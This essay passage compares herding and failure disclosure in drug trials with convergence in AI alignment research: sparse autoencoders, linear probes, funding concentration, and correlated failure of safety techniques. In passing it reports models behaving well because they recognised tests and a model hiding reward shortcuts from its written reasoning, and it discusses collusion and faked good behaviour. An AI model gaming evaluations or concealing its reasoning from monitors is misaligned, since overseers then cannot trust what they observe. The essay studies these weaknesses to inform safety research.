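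If the safe line offers a profit of $10 million, payments of $4.7 million to the slower company and $1.8 million to the faster one are enough, and they recover $22 million of lost value. The slower company gets more because disclosing a dead end brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. Akcigit and Liu don't claim that the scheme is practical. Somebody would have to verify that a line of research was a dead end, and a single failed trial seldom proves that.

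### What companies learn from rivals' failures

Companies respond to the failures they hear about. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) tracked 10,639 phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing a drug with a disease, using a commercial database that recorded when companies announced they were stopping a project. It compared how often companies stopped projects in the six months after a rival's failure with how often they stopped projects of the same age, in the same disease area, without such news.

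| Rival's failed drug | Change in the rate of stopping |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same target | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same target | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different target | No significant change |

When a rival's drug fails, the failure is a warning about its target, but it also leaves more of the market for the remaining competitors. For companies with drugs on the same target, the warning clearly mattered more than the market opportunity. When the failed drug had a different target and there were few other competitors, companies became more likely to continue developing their own drugs.

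Krieger found good evidence that the news of a rival's failure itself changed companies' decisions. Similar drugs can fail at about the same time without companies learning from each other, but the results were much the same among younger projects, most of which would not yet have finished their own trials. Companies were also no more likely to stop in the nine months before the rival's announcement.

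In 2018, Incyte announced the failure of epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Most companies carried on, though. On average, they stopped 1.2% of active phase 2 projects each quarter. The closest kind of warning more than doubled that rate, to about 2.5%, so roughly 95% of projects would still have been officially active six months later. Companies had probably already abandoned some of those, because they don't always announce that they have given up on a drug.

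Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have kept phase 2 projects going for another 1,683 quarters in total, an increase of 3.7%. He estimates that they moved more than $2 billion elsewhere. That is only about $110 million a year over 18 years, but the estimate leaves out companies that never started a project because they had seen others fail. We also can't tell from it whether the companies that stopped were right to.

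These figures describe what companies already learn, while Akcigit and Liu compare complete secrecy with complete sharing. Neither study measures what companies would save by sharing more than they do now. Rivals usually hear when a drug fails in trials, so the largest remaining gains would probably come from learning why it failed and from learning about research that never reaches a trial.

### The legal duty to report results

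US law requires sponsors to report the results of many trials in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the duty comes from a 2007 statute and applies to good and bad results, whether or not the drug reaches the market. The deadline is normally one year after the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for its main outcome. Phase 1 trials are exempt.

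Many sponsors miss the deadline for reporting results. According to the FDA (2026), the registry has no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law and are past their deadline. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results* notes that some of these trials appear to have had permission to report late or to have had results still in quality review, so a reminder doesn't prove that a sponsor broke the law.

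The FDA can fine sponsors and researchers up to $10,000 a day for failing to publish required trial results. But it has issued no such fines in the past five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

Even reports filed on time often appear after rivals have learned of a failure. In Krieger's data, firms responded to a close rival's failure within six months, well before the legal deadline for reporting results. The registry is more useful for details such as dropout numbers and side effects, which can help a rival work out what went wrong.

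There is little direct evidence that the reporting law has prevented duplication. Krieger measured responses to companies' announcements, not to results in the registry. Rivals kept recruiting thousands of patients even after the TIGIT failures were public.

### Pooled data from Alzheimer's trials

Companies have also pooled some of their Alzheimer's data. In 2008 the Critical Path Institute, an American nonprofit that works with the FDA, formed a coalition with drug companies, regulators and patient groups. *Alzheimer’s disease patient groups derived from a multivariate analysis* used an early version of the coalition's database, which covered 6,500 patients from 24 trials. That is less than 4% of the participants Cummings and colleagues counted in Alzheimer's trials from 1995 to 2021.

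Companies shared only limited information about their failures. *APOE-ε4 allele[s]-associated adverse events reported from placebo arm in clinical trials* describes a dataset of thousands of patients from placebo groups, without the names of the drugs or trials. Researchers can use the dataset to study how Alzheimer's progresses in people who didn't get the experimental drug, but not to learn which drugs failed or why.

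Researchers have still found good uses for the data. *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* reports that the coalition published the first common data standard for Alzheimer's and helped build a mathematical model of how the disease progresses. *Critical Path for Alzheimer’s Disease (CPAD) Consortium* (Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues, 2025) explains that such models let a company simulate a trial before running it. *Transforming Drug Development for Neurological Disorders* reports that regulators have endorsed several tools of this kind from the institute's groups.

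The placebo data can also provide an outside comparison group. *Assessment of clinical and neuroimaging efficacy of treatment targeting tau pathology* compared patients on a tau drug with similar patients from the database. The researchers finalized their analysis plan a week before receiving the data, which made it harder to choose a method that favored the drug. But they could not randomly assign patients to the two groups, so the comparison has the same weakness as the long-term comparisons for lecanemab and donanemab.

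Because contributions are voluntary, companies can share their data as late as they like. Some data could be available long before a trial ends. *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* (Jimenez-Maggiora, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes sharing the scans, genetic data and test scores collected before treatment in A4, the solanezumab prevention trial. A4 finished enrolling in 2017 and reported its results in 2023.

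Pooling placebo data can improve trial design and may reduce the number of patients who have to take a placebo. But companies can't learn from these data that a rival has already tested the same target and failed.

### Arch2POCM and open tests of new targets

Norman, Bountra and colleagues (2011), in *Leveraging Crowdsourcing to Facilitate the Discovery of New Medicines*, proposed that companies test new targets together before competing over them. Under the plan, called Arch2POCM, the partners would develop compounds against untested targets and run the clinical trials needed to show whether the mechanism worked. BioCentury's *Making the case for precompetitive clinical development* reports that the researchers wanted no patents and no restrictions on access to the data, so that companies could stop running redundant programmes.

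Suppose five companies would each spend $40 million on a phase 2 trial to learn that the same target is useless. Replacing these with one open trial would save $160 million. Two open trials, using different molecules in case one is faulty, would still save $120 million. Companies would also learn the result as soon as the partners did, instead of waiting for a rival to announce it.

One of the organizations behind the plan was the Structural Genomics Consortium, a partnership of companies and public bodies that already did early research without patents. Pfizer and Lilly's Canadian arm joined in 2011, and RAPS (2011) reported that the consortium intended to extend this cooperation into phase 2.

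The consortium is best known for work at a much earlier stage. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) says it has released more than 4,000 protein structures and more than 200 chemical probes, compounds that researchers use to study what a protein does. According to the Acceleration Consortium (2026), it is also part of Target 2035, which aims to produce a compound to act on each human protein by 2035. These tools save other laboratories from making their own. They don't show whether acting on a protein helps patients, so their success is not evidence that open phase 2 trials would prevent duplication.

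Open tools can also bring more companies to a target. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* describes ten trials that had followed one open project by early 2015, nine of them registered by small or start-up companies. It presents this as a success because the tools helped companies that might otherwise have struggled to enter. But the risk of duplication grows as more companies enter.

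### Objections to disclosure

If everyone learns the result of a test, each company has a reason to let someone else pay for it. Suppose a test costs $35 million and has a 20% chance of a success worth $150 million. A company that runs it loses $5 million on average. If keeping a failure secret gives the company a head start worth $10 million elsewhere, it makes $3 million on average and runs the test. Compulsory disclosure removes the head start, so the company cancels the test. A payment of $7 million for each disclosed failure would make the test worthwhile again, with an average profit of $600,000.

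This problem is probably worst for unusual drugs. Frankel and colleagues found that these drugs lead to more successful drugs later, and rivals can develop some of those.

But a company that has to disclose its own failures also learns about everyone else's. Krieger argues that this makes risky projects more attractive, because a company can stop early if a rival's drug fails. In his data, companies were 24% more likely to stop a project at any given time if it had more rivals than average on the same target, which he takes as a sign that they had started riskier projects. They might also have stopped more often because crowded targets are worse bets. Drug companies have a reason not to wait for others to go first, since their patents are running out in the meantime.

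Disclosure can also turn companies against a sound target. Krieger cites a study of AstraZeneca's projects in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from acting on the intended target and half from side effects elsewhere in the body. A rival that hears only that a drug was unsafe can't tell which kind of failure it was. A report that a drug didn't work is also ambiguous, because the failure is only weak evidence against the target if the drug barely acted on it. A useful report would include the dose, the patients and the evidence that the drug acted on its target. Companies have more reason to withhold those details than the fact of failure, because those details could help a rival design a better drug.

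Even accurate results can reduce the variety of approaches if everyone responds to them in the same way, as in Zollman's simulations. Krieger warns that learning from rivals can cause companies to herd away from a field as well as into it. Companies would have herded away from CETP inhibitors if Merck had stopped when Roche and Lilly did.

Secrecy doesn't reliably preserve variety either. In Akcigit and Liu's model, when the slower company hears nothing from its rival, it abandons a line of research that may be good. Krieger, like Hopenhayn and Squintani, would rather subsidize neglected lines of research. An abandoned target would be a good candidate for a subsidy when published results suggest that the problem was the first drug rather than the target.

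## Sparse autoencoders: convergence on one method in alignment research

Alignment researchers seldom patent their methods and don't need a regulator's approval to use them, so they have less reason than drug companies to hide failures. Even so, many of them converged on one method in 2023 and 2024, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs are a tool for interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Its developers can read every number but don't know what most of them mean. If they did, they could check whether a model behaves well because it has good aims or because it has detected a test.

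### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first tried to understand models by studying individual neurons, the units that make up the network. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model reacted to both cats' faces and the front ends of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

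An SAE is a second network trained to recover those patterns. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few dictionary items. One SAE that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 9B model has about 131,000 items and uses about 114 of them at a time. To find out what an item means, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly, or ask another language model to do so.

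If x is a list of activations, the SAE first works out how strongly each item is present, f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then adds up the items in those proportions to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the original design, training adjusts the SAE to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using items, and λ sets its size. If λ is 0.1, using an item at strength 2 adds a penalty of 0.2, so it lowers the total only if it cuts the squared error by more than 0.2. Some later designs penalize or limit the number of active items instead. The formula has no term for whether an item means something to a person. Researchers hoped that the shortest description of the activations would use the model's own concepts, but that hypothesis could be false even if the training went perfectly.

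### The convergence of 2023 and 2024

The first results came from Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023 and from Anthropic on 4 October, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small one-layer language model. The typical neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for readability, and the SAE's items scored much higher. In May 2024 Anthropic reported dictionaries of up to 34 million items for Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June OpenAI reported one with 16 million for GPT-4. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so academics no longer had to train their own.

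Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2025, said that research on models' inner mechanisms had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs had been the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half. A reliable count of SAE papers is hard to find, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give some idea of the kind of work people did in the introduction to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They cite about 15 papers that improved SAEs, trained large sets of them, built benchmarks or studied models with them, and seven that tested SAEs on a practical task. Of those seven, five found at least some favourable results and two found none.

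### Reconstruction as a surrogate endpoint

Most developers judged an SAE by how accurately it reconstructed activations with a given number of items. This score was a surrogate endpoint, because people assumed that an SAE that scored better would tell them more about the model.

Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, warned early on that the scores were worse than they looked. He wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's SAE paper, basically agreed. Nanda thought the point seemed true, though hard to quantify, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

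A later experiment showed that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an SAE has found the right concepts, just as raising HDL didn't guarantee fewer heart attacks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many an SAE found. In the first version of the paper, SAEs found only 9%. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, limits the claim to three of four designs, which found 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may differ from this artificial data.

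### Tests against simple probes

The obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations using labelled examples. A probe learns one distinction, such as whether a request is harmful or harmless. Researchers can also train a probe on a few SAE items instead of the raw activations. Many expected such a probe to rely on meaningful concepts and so to work better with few training examples or unfamiliar data.

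Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline appeared on the front page. They started with five ordinary methods, added SAE probes, and for each task used whichever method did best on validation examples. With plenty of training data, they used an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes made no meaningful difference when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not respond to it in French.

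Anthropic reported in October 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's dataset, so they investigated the result with 60 datasets of their own. An SAE probe can read a whole prompt or only its last token (a word or part of a word). The table shows how much the SAE probe's success depended on what the ordinary probe could read.

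| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever works better | Whichever works better | 8.7% |

Anthropic let both kinds of probe read the whole prompt, but it combined tokens in a way that suits SAE features and works poorly on raw activations. Its result favouring SAE probes may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

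Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's own test, detecting whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's safety training. The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It scored the probes by the chance that they ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

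The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts dropped by 0.048. It would rank about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 when trained on the real activations.

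The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, but that a real breakthrough would have produced more clear successes by then. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs.

These two studies are not fully independent, because both relied on Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. A flaw in those SAEs could have spoiled both sets of results. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests with a Llama model and a different set of SAEs, and other studies had found that SAEs were worse than simpler methods at steering models or removing knowledge from them.

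The test also couldn't fully establish whether the SAEs were badly made or the approach itself was wrong, just as a failed drug trial can leave it unclear whether the drug was poor or its target was wrong. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect SAE would have beaten the linear probe, because "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

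Researchers have to know what they are looking for to train a probe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that a probe for cats may be biased towards the contexts its makers thought of, or may miss some of the model's cat concepts. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find things nobody thought to look for. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blogger calls the field's rejection of SAEs an "overcorrection".

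Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, agrees about this use and credits SAEs with helping to show that models plan ahead and track which people and places they know facts about. SAEs also helped researchers uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model.

SAEs were also useful in the harmful-intent project. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data before training its final probes, so the SAEs helped improve the results of the linear probe, which outperformed them.

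Simpler tools can sometimes find what an SAE finds. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to discover that the AI-written text in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. They then found that they could have spotted this from the tokens that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. The SAE's advantage was partly convenience, because other people had already trained it and put descriptions of its features online. The best argument for SAEs would be a problem they revealed that a competent team without them had missed, but these examples don't establish that this has happened.

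### Changing priorities in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had also given up its wider aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and turned to problems with measurable results. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE work by tracking reconstruction instead of practical tasks. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it wanted.

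One of the team's examples of a better approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a pattern for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the pattern from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

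Anthropic kept working on SAEs for longer. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new variant. By then, the company had also found another way to read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. Like an SAE, this method passes activations through something readable, but it uses ordinary text instead of a dictionary. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

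That autumn, some researchers challenged superposition itself. Nick Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah on the 2019 discovery that introduced the idea, a circuit in an image model that seemed to store a car feature in dog neurons. He now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the circuit, and he knows of no second published example of the right kind. He estimates that in one modern language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative activity separately.

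In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

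If Cammarata is right, SAE researchers were trying to separate features that were never badly mixed together, and their projects could all fail for the same reason because they all depended on superposition. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and he and Tigges work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. Shone and Dunlap's figure is also compatible with neurons that have several meanings but express only one at a time. One neuron in their study promotes the word "John" both as the name of a password-cracking program and as the author of a Gospel.

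New evidence in favour of SAEs appeared in the same months. Critics had complained that an SAE's items change and split when researchers enlarge its dictionary, which would be odd if the items were the model's real concepts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 items and found that the larger ones kept many of the smaller ones' items. This makes the items look less arbitrary. But the SAEs came from two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Stable items may also still be less useful than a probe.

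On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction. The team's main aim had been to explain networks fully by breaking them into readable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but Lindsey attributes the change mostly to new needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. The company also has to investigate real incidents where it matters what the model was "thinking". The announcement is therefore stronger evidence of a change in priorities than of SAEs failing.

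### Comparing SAEs with the drug cases

Starting to work on SAEs in late 2023 was reasonable. Neurons seemed uninterpretable with the tools available then, and the first SAEs found interpretable features without labeled data. If the method had worked as hoped, it would have made nearly everything else in interpretability easier. As with amyloid, it is harder to defend how heavily the field committed. Linear probes already existed, and comparing SAEs with them early on would have cost far less than a phase 2 trial.

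It is less clear how much of the convergence was herding. Researchers could have read the 2023 papers and independently reached the same conclusion. Free SAEs and ready-made descriptions then made the method easier to use, as the standard mice made amyloid drugs easier to test.

The projects were mostly distinct attempts, though they shared assumptions. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including two on the same day. The designs used different ways to balance accuracy against the number of dictionary items used, and one of the last, the Matryoshka SAE, fixed some known faults. But newer designs did not make significantly better probes. Training SAEs on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma was useful replication because it showed that the method could be applied to large models from different companies. It could not show whether the dictionaries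 were useful, and on that question the projects were correlated bets.

Negative results were published quickly once somebody had run the tests. Anthropic reported a favourable result in October 2024, and a stronger comparison followed by February 2025. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their new results were "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Google DeepMind published its failure along with its decision to change course, whereas TIGIT companies kept recruiting patients for years after the first failed trials. The longer delay came before the tests, since nearly 18 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and Google DeepMind's report. Other failures may never have been written up. Smith and colleagues released theirs as informal notes because they didn't think the material suited a paper.

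Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the work's cost. Even if 200 researchers had worked only on SAEs for those 18 months, at a made-up figure of $400,000 each per year including computing, the total would be $120 million. That is about a fortieth of the rough estimate for the anti-amyloid antibody trials. Some of the money also paid for skills and software that the same researchers now use on other problems.

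The lost time could matter more than the money. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and thought companies could already use them as monitors for unsafe behaviour that need little compute. If work on SAEs delayed such monitors by a year, that was a real loss, but there is no good evidence of how many SAE researchers would otherwise have built them.

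## How far alignment organizations make the same bets

Many alignment researchers adopted SAEs, but the popularity of one method doesn't show how concentrated the whole field is. Alignment projects have no registry like those for drug trials. The best available figures count papers, staff and grants, and each count misses a large part of the field.

### Papers and people

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty of them were about either better ways to train models on human feedback (39% of all the papers) or mechanistic interpretability (24%). None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of a model that may be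 trying to cause harm.

Those figures are more than two years old. A newer survey by the research group Arb, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers all kinds of organizations over the year to November 2025. It groups their work into research agendas, each with a shared method or a shared theory of how to make AI safe. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find flaws, had the most listed outputs (57), followed by the family of methods that includes SAEs (44). Control had 22, and debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, had six.

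Listed outputs are a poor guide to effort, though. The field's largest bet by number of people is "iterative alignment", which mostly means adjusting models at the big companies so that they behave as intended. The survey roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it, but lists only 16 outputs for the main form of this work.

Each entry in the survey reflects only about two hours of work, and a commenter from one organization pointed out that three titles in its entry didn't exist. According to its *Methodology* page, the survey mostly captures problems that researchers can already write papers about. It probably misses some of the most unusual bets, which would make the field look more uniform than it is.

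Organizations that all say they work on alignment can also have different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of AI alignment: systems that reliably do what users ask, systems that don't worsen social problems, and systems that won't try to take over. These goals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable, but someone worried about a takeover may object because the training also makes the model more capable.

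### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that the organization, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and counts Coefficient's grants slightly more broadly. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient gave 72%. The expected total for 2026 is $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient would give 54%. Coefficient's share is falling because other funders' giving is growing even faster.

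Both percentages are rough. Some grants pass through a second funder and are counted twice, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is listed at $250 million but had not published a list of its AI grants by November. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If that spending had equalled all the listed grants in 2025, Coefficient's share of the combined total would have been 36%.

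Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund share a major donor. Coefficient gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Different people chose those grants, however, so the two funders can still make different bets.

A dominant funder can back several different ideas. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. But one team's mistakes in judgement can affect most of the field's grants at once. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. An unusual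 proposal therefore has a better chance than Ruth Itzhaki had with four reviewers, but fewer people can spot a mistake.

### Why groups might choose alike

Applicants have few other funders to turn to. In 2025 the research group FAR.AI had backing from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, three of the funders on Manifund's list, although *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes its backers as diverse. Staff also move between funders. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

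Training programmes can pass on the same assumptions to many newcomers. BlueDot Impact began as a training organization and now also funds people's first projects. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. Small grants to many people could produce a wide range of projects, or many similar ones if the applicants have all taken the same course.

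Researchers also share tools and ideas. Two of the main tests of SAEs used the same set of SAEs on the same Google model. Paul Christiano co-wrote founding papers on three well-known alignment techniques: learning from human feedback, debate and iterated amplification. Techniques that the same person helped invent may share assumptions that an outsider would have questioned.

AI safety researchers seldom work with researchers in AI ethics, a field that deals more with present harms such as bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 conference papers from the two fields and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that 95% of 3,555 papers did not engage with the other field's concerns. This separation could protect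 shared assumptions from criticism, but it could also keep two different research traditions alive. Neither study shows that groups within AI safety think alike.

Nobody has measured how much any of these influences changes what researchers choose to work on.

### Techniques that would fail together

Whether two groups use the same method does not determine whether they will fail for the same reason. Joint failure matters more for safety than overlap in methods, because AI companies increasingly combine several imperfect protections and hope that at least one will hold.

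*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the risk of correlated failure with an example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%, and nine of them add no protection. The actual correlation could be in between, but even a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten would make joint failure about 100 million times as likely as it would be under independence.

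Dung and Mai compare debate with six other techniques. Learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Learning from AI feedback uses another model's ratings instead. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for AIs to solve, and a new model learns from the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

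The table shows which techniques Dung and Mai think each of seven conditions could defeat. It leaves out three cases they mark as unclear.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will accept | Amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
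| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fit most easily into the way companies train models today, but five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. Adding representation engineering leaves only two conditions that could make every technique fail, and adding debate as well leaves only one, which is that good behaviour fails to carry over. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice or that it combines well with the others.

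Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Each entry in their table is a judgement based on the literature, and some are doubtful. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They give no probabilities, so an unlikely condition counts as much as a likely one. They also leave out monitoring and control, which companies could use to catch what training misses. The overlap between the three common techniques is the most believable result, because all three train similar models on somebody's judgement of their answers.

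### Relying on what models write

A more concrete shared weakness is reliance on models' written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of deception or of awareness that the model is being tested. The Arb survey lists 17 outputs on monitoring this reasoning. All such monitoring depends on models writing down what matters, so it will all get worse at once if they stop.

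*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

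Adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Suppose a model leaves a third of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 90% of the ones it mentions. One monitor then catches 60% of all shortcuts, and a second, independent one raises that only to 66%. No number of such monitors can catch more than two-thirds. Pairing the first monitor with a much weaker check that doesn't use the reasoning, such as a probe that catches 30% of all shortcuts, would raise the total from 60% to 72% if the two worked independently.

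Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy removes one cause of the problem, but it doesn't help when models work out answers without writing anything down, which Lindsey says is becoming more common.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Alignment research has several of the features that caused trouble in drug development. Many projects share assumptions that few of them test, and a promising result or a free tool can draw many researchers to the same approach. Early tests can also be too weak to settle much, as with the first anti-amyloid antibodies and the reconstruction scores for SAEs.

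The biggest difference from drug development is that alignment has no decisive test like a phase 3 trial, which can show whether patients live longer. Some alignment methods are meant for systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers can only test them on today's models and hope the results carry over. Models may also recognize a test and behave better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A bad bet in alignment could last longer than the one on TIGIT because no single result would clearly refute it.

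Alignment research also has no patent race, but companies have commercial reasons to prefer some methods. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour safety research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulations or makes their products more useful. Since rivals share these incentives, they can settle on the same methods without copying one another.

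Alignment researchers publish faster than medical researchers, as the SAE case showed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often release new work as preprints and blog posts, and that the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. This spreads negative results quickly, but it also spreads fashionable ideas that nobody has checked.

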